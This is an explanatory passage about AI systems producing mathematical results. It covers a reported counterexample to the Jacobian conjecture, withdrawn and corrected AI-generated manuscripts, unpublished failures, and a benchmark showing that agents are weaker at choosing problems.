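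Some answers to unsolved problems can be checked quickly. The Jacobian conjecture of 1939 concerns polynomial maps, which move each point according to a formula. For example, one such map takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² from the second coordinate undoes it. The conjecture said that if a polynomial map changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map must undo it. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample in three-dimensional space. The post announcing it was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that others had verified it by the next morning.

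Without such checks, more mistakes go undetected. Huxiu reports that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October and the next day withdrew three and repaired 14 because of a sign error. Xie's survey lists a formal proof of the main result for only about half of the 38 families it covers.

Announced results also leave out most failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. One exception is Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), which reported in August that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it improved a related result. By late November Anthropic had released a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, so a published failure can go out of date within months.

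A lawyer who asks a language model for a contract under a law passed last month has no program to reject bad drafts, so the first draft needs to be right. TheoPhysEval is closer to this situation than the famous proofs are, because each agent got one run at each problem. But experts wrote its questions and had already decided exactly what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues found that current agents are less good at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard.
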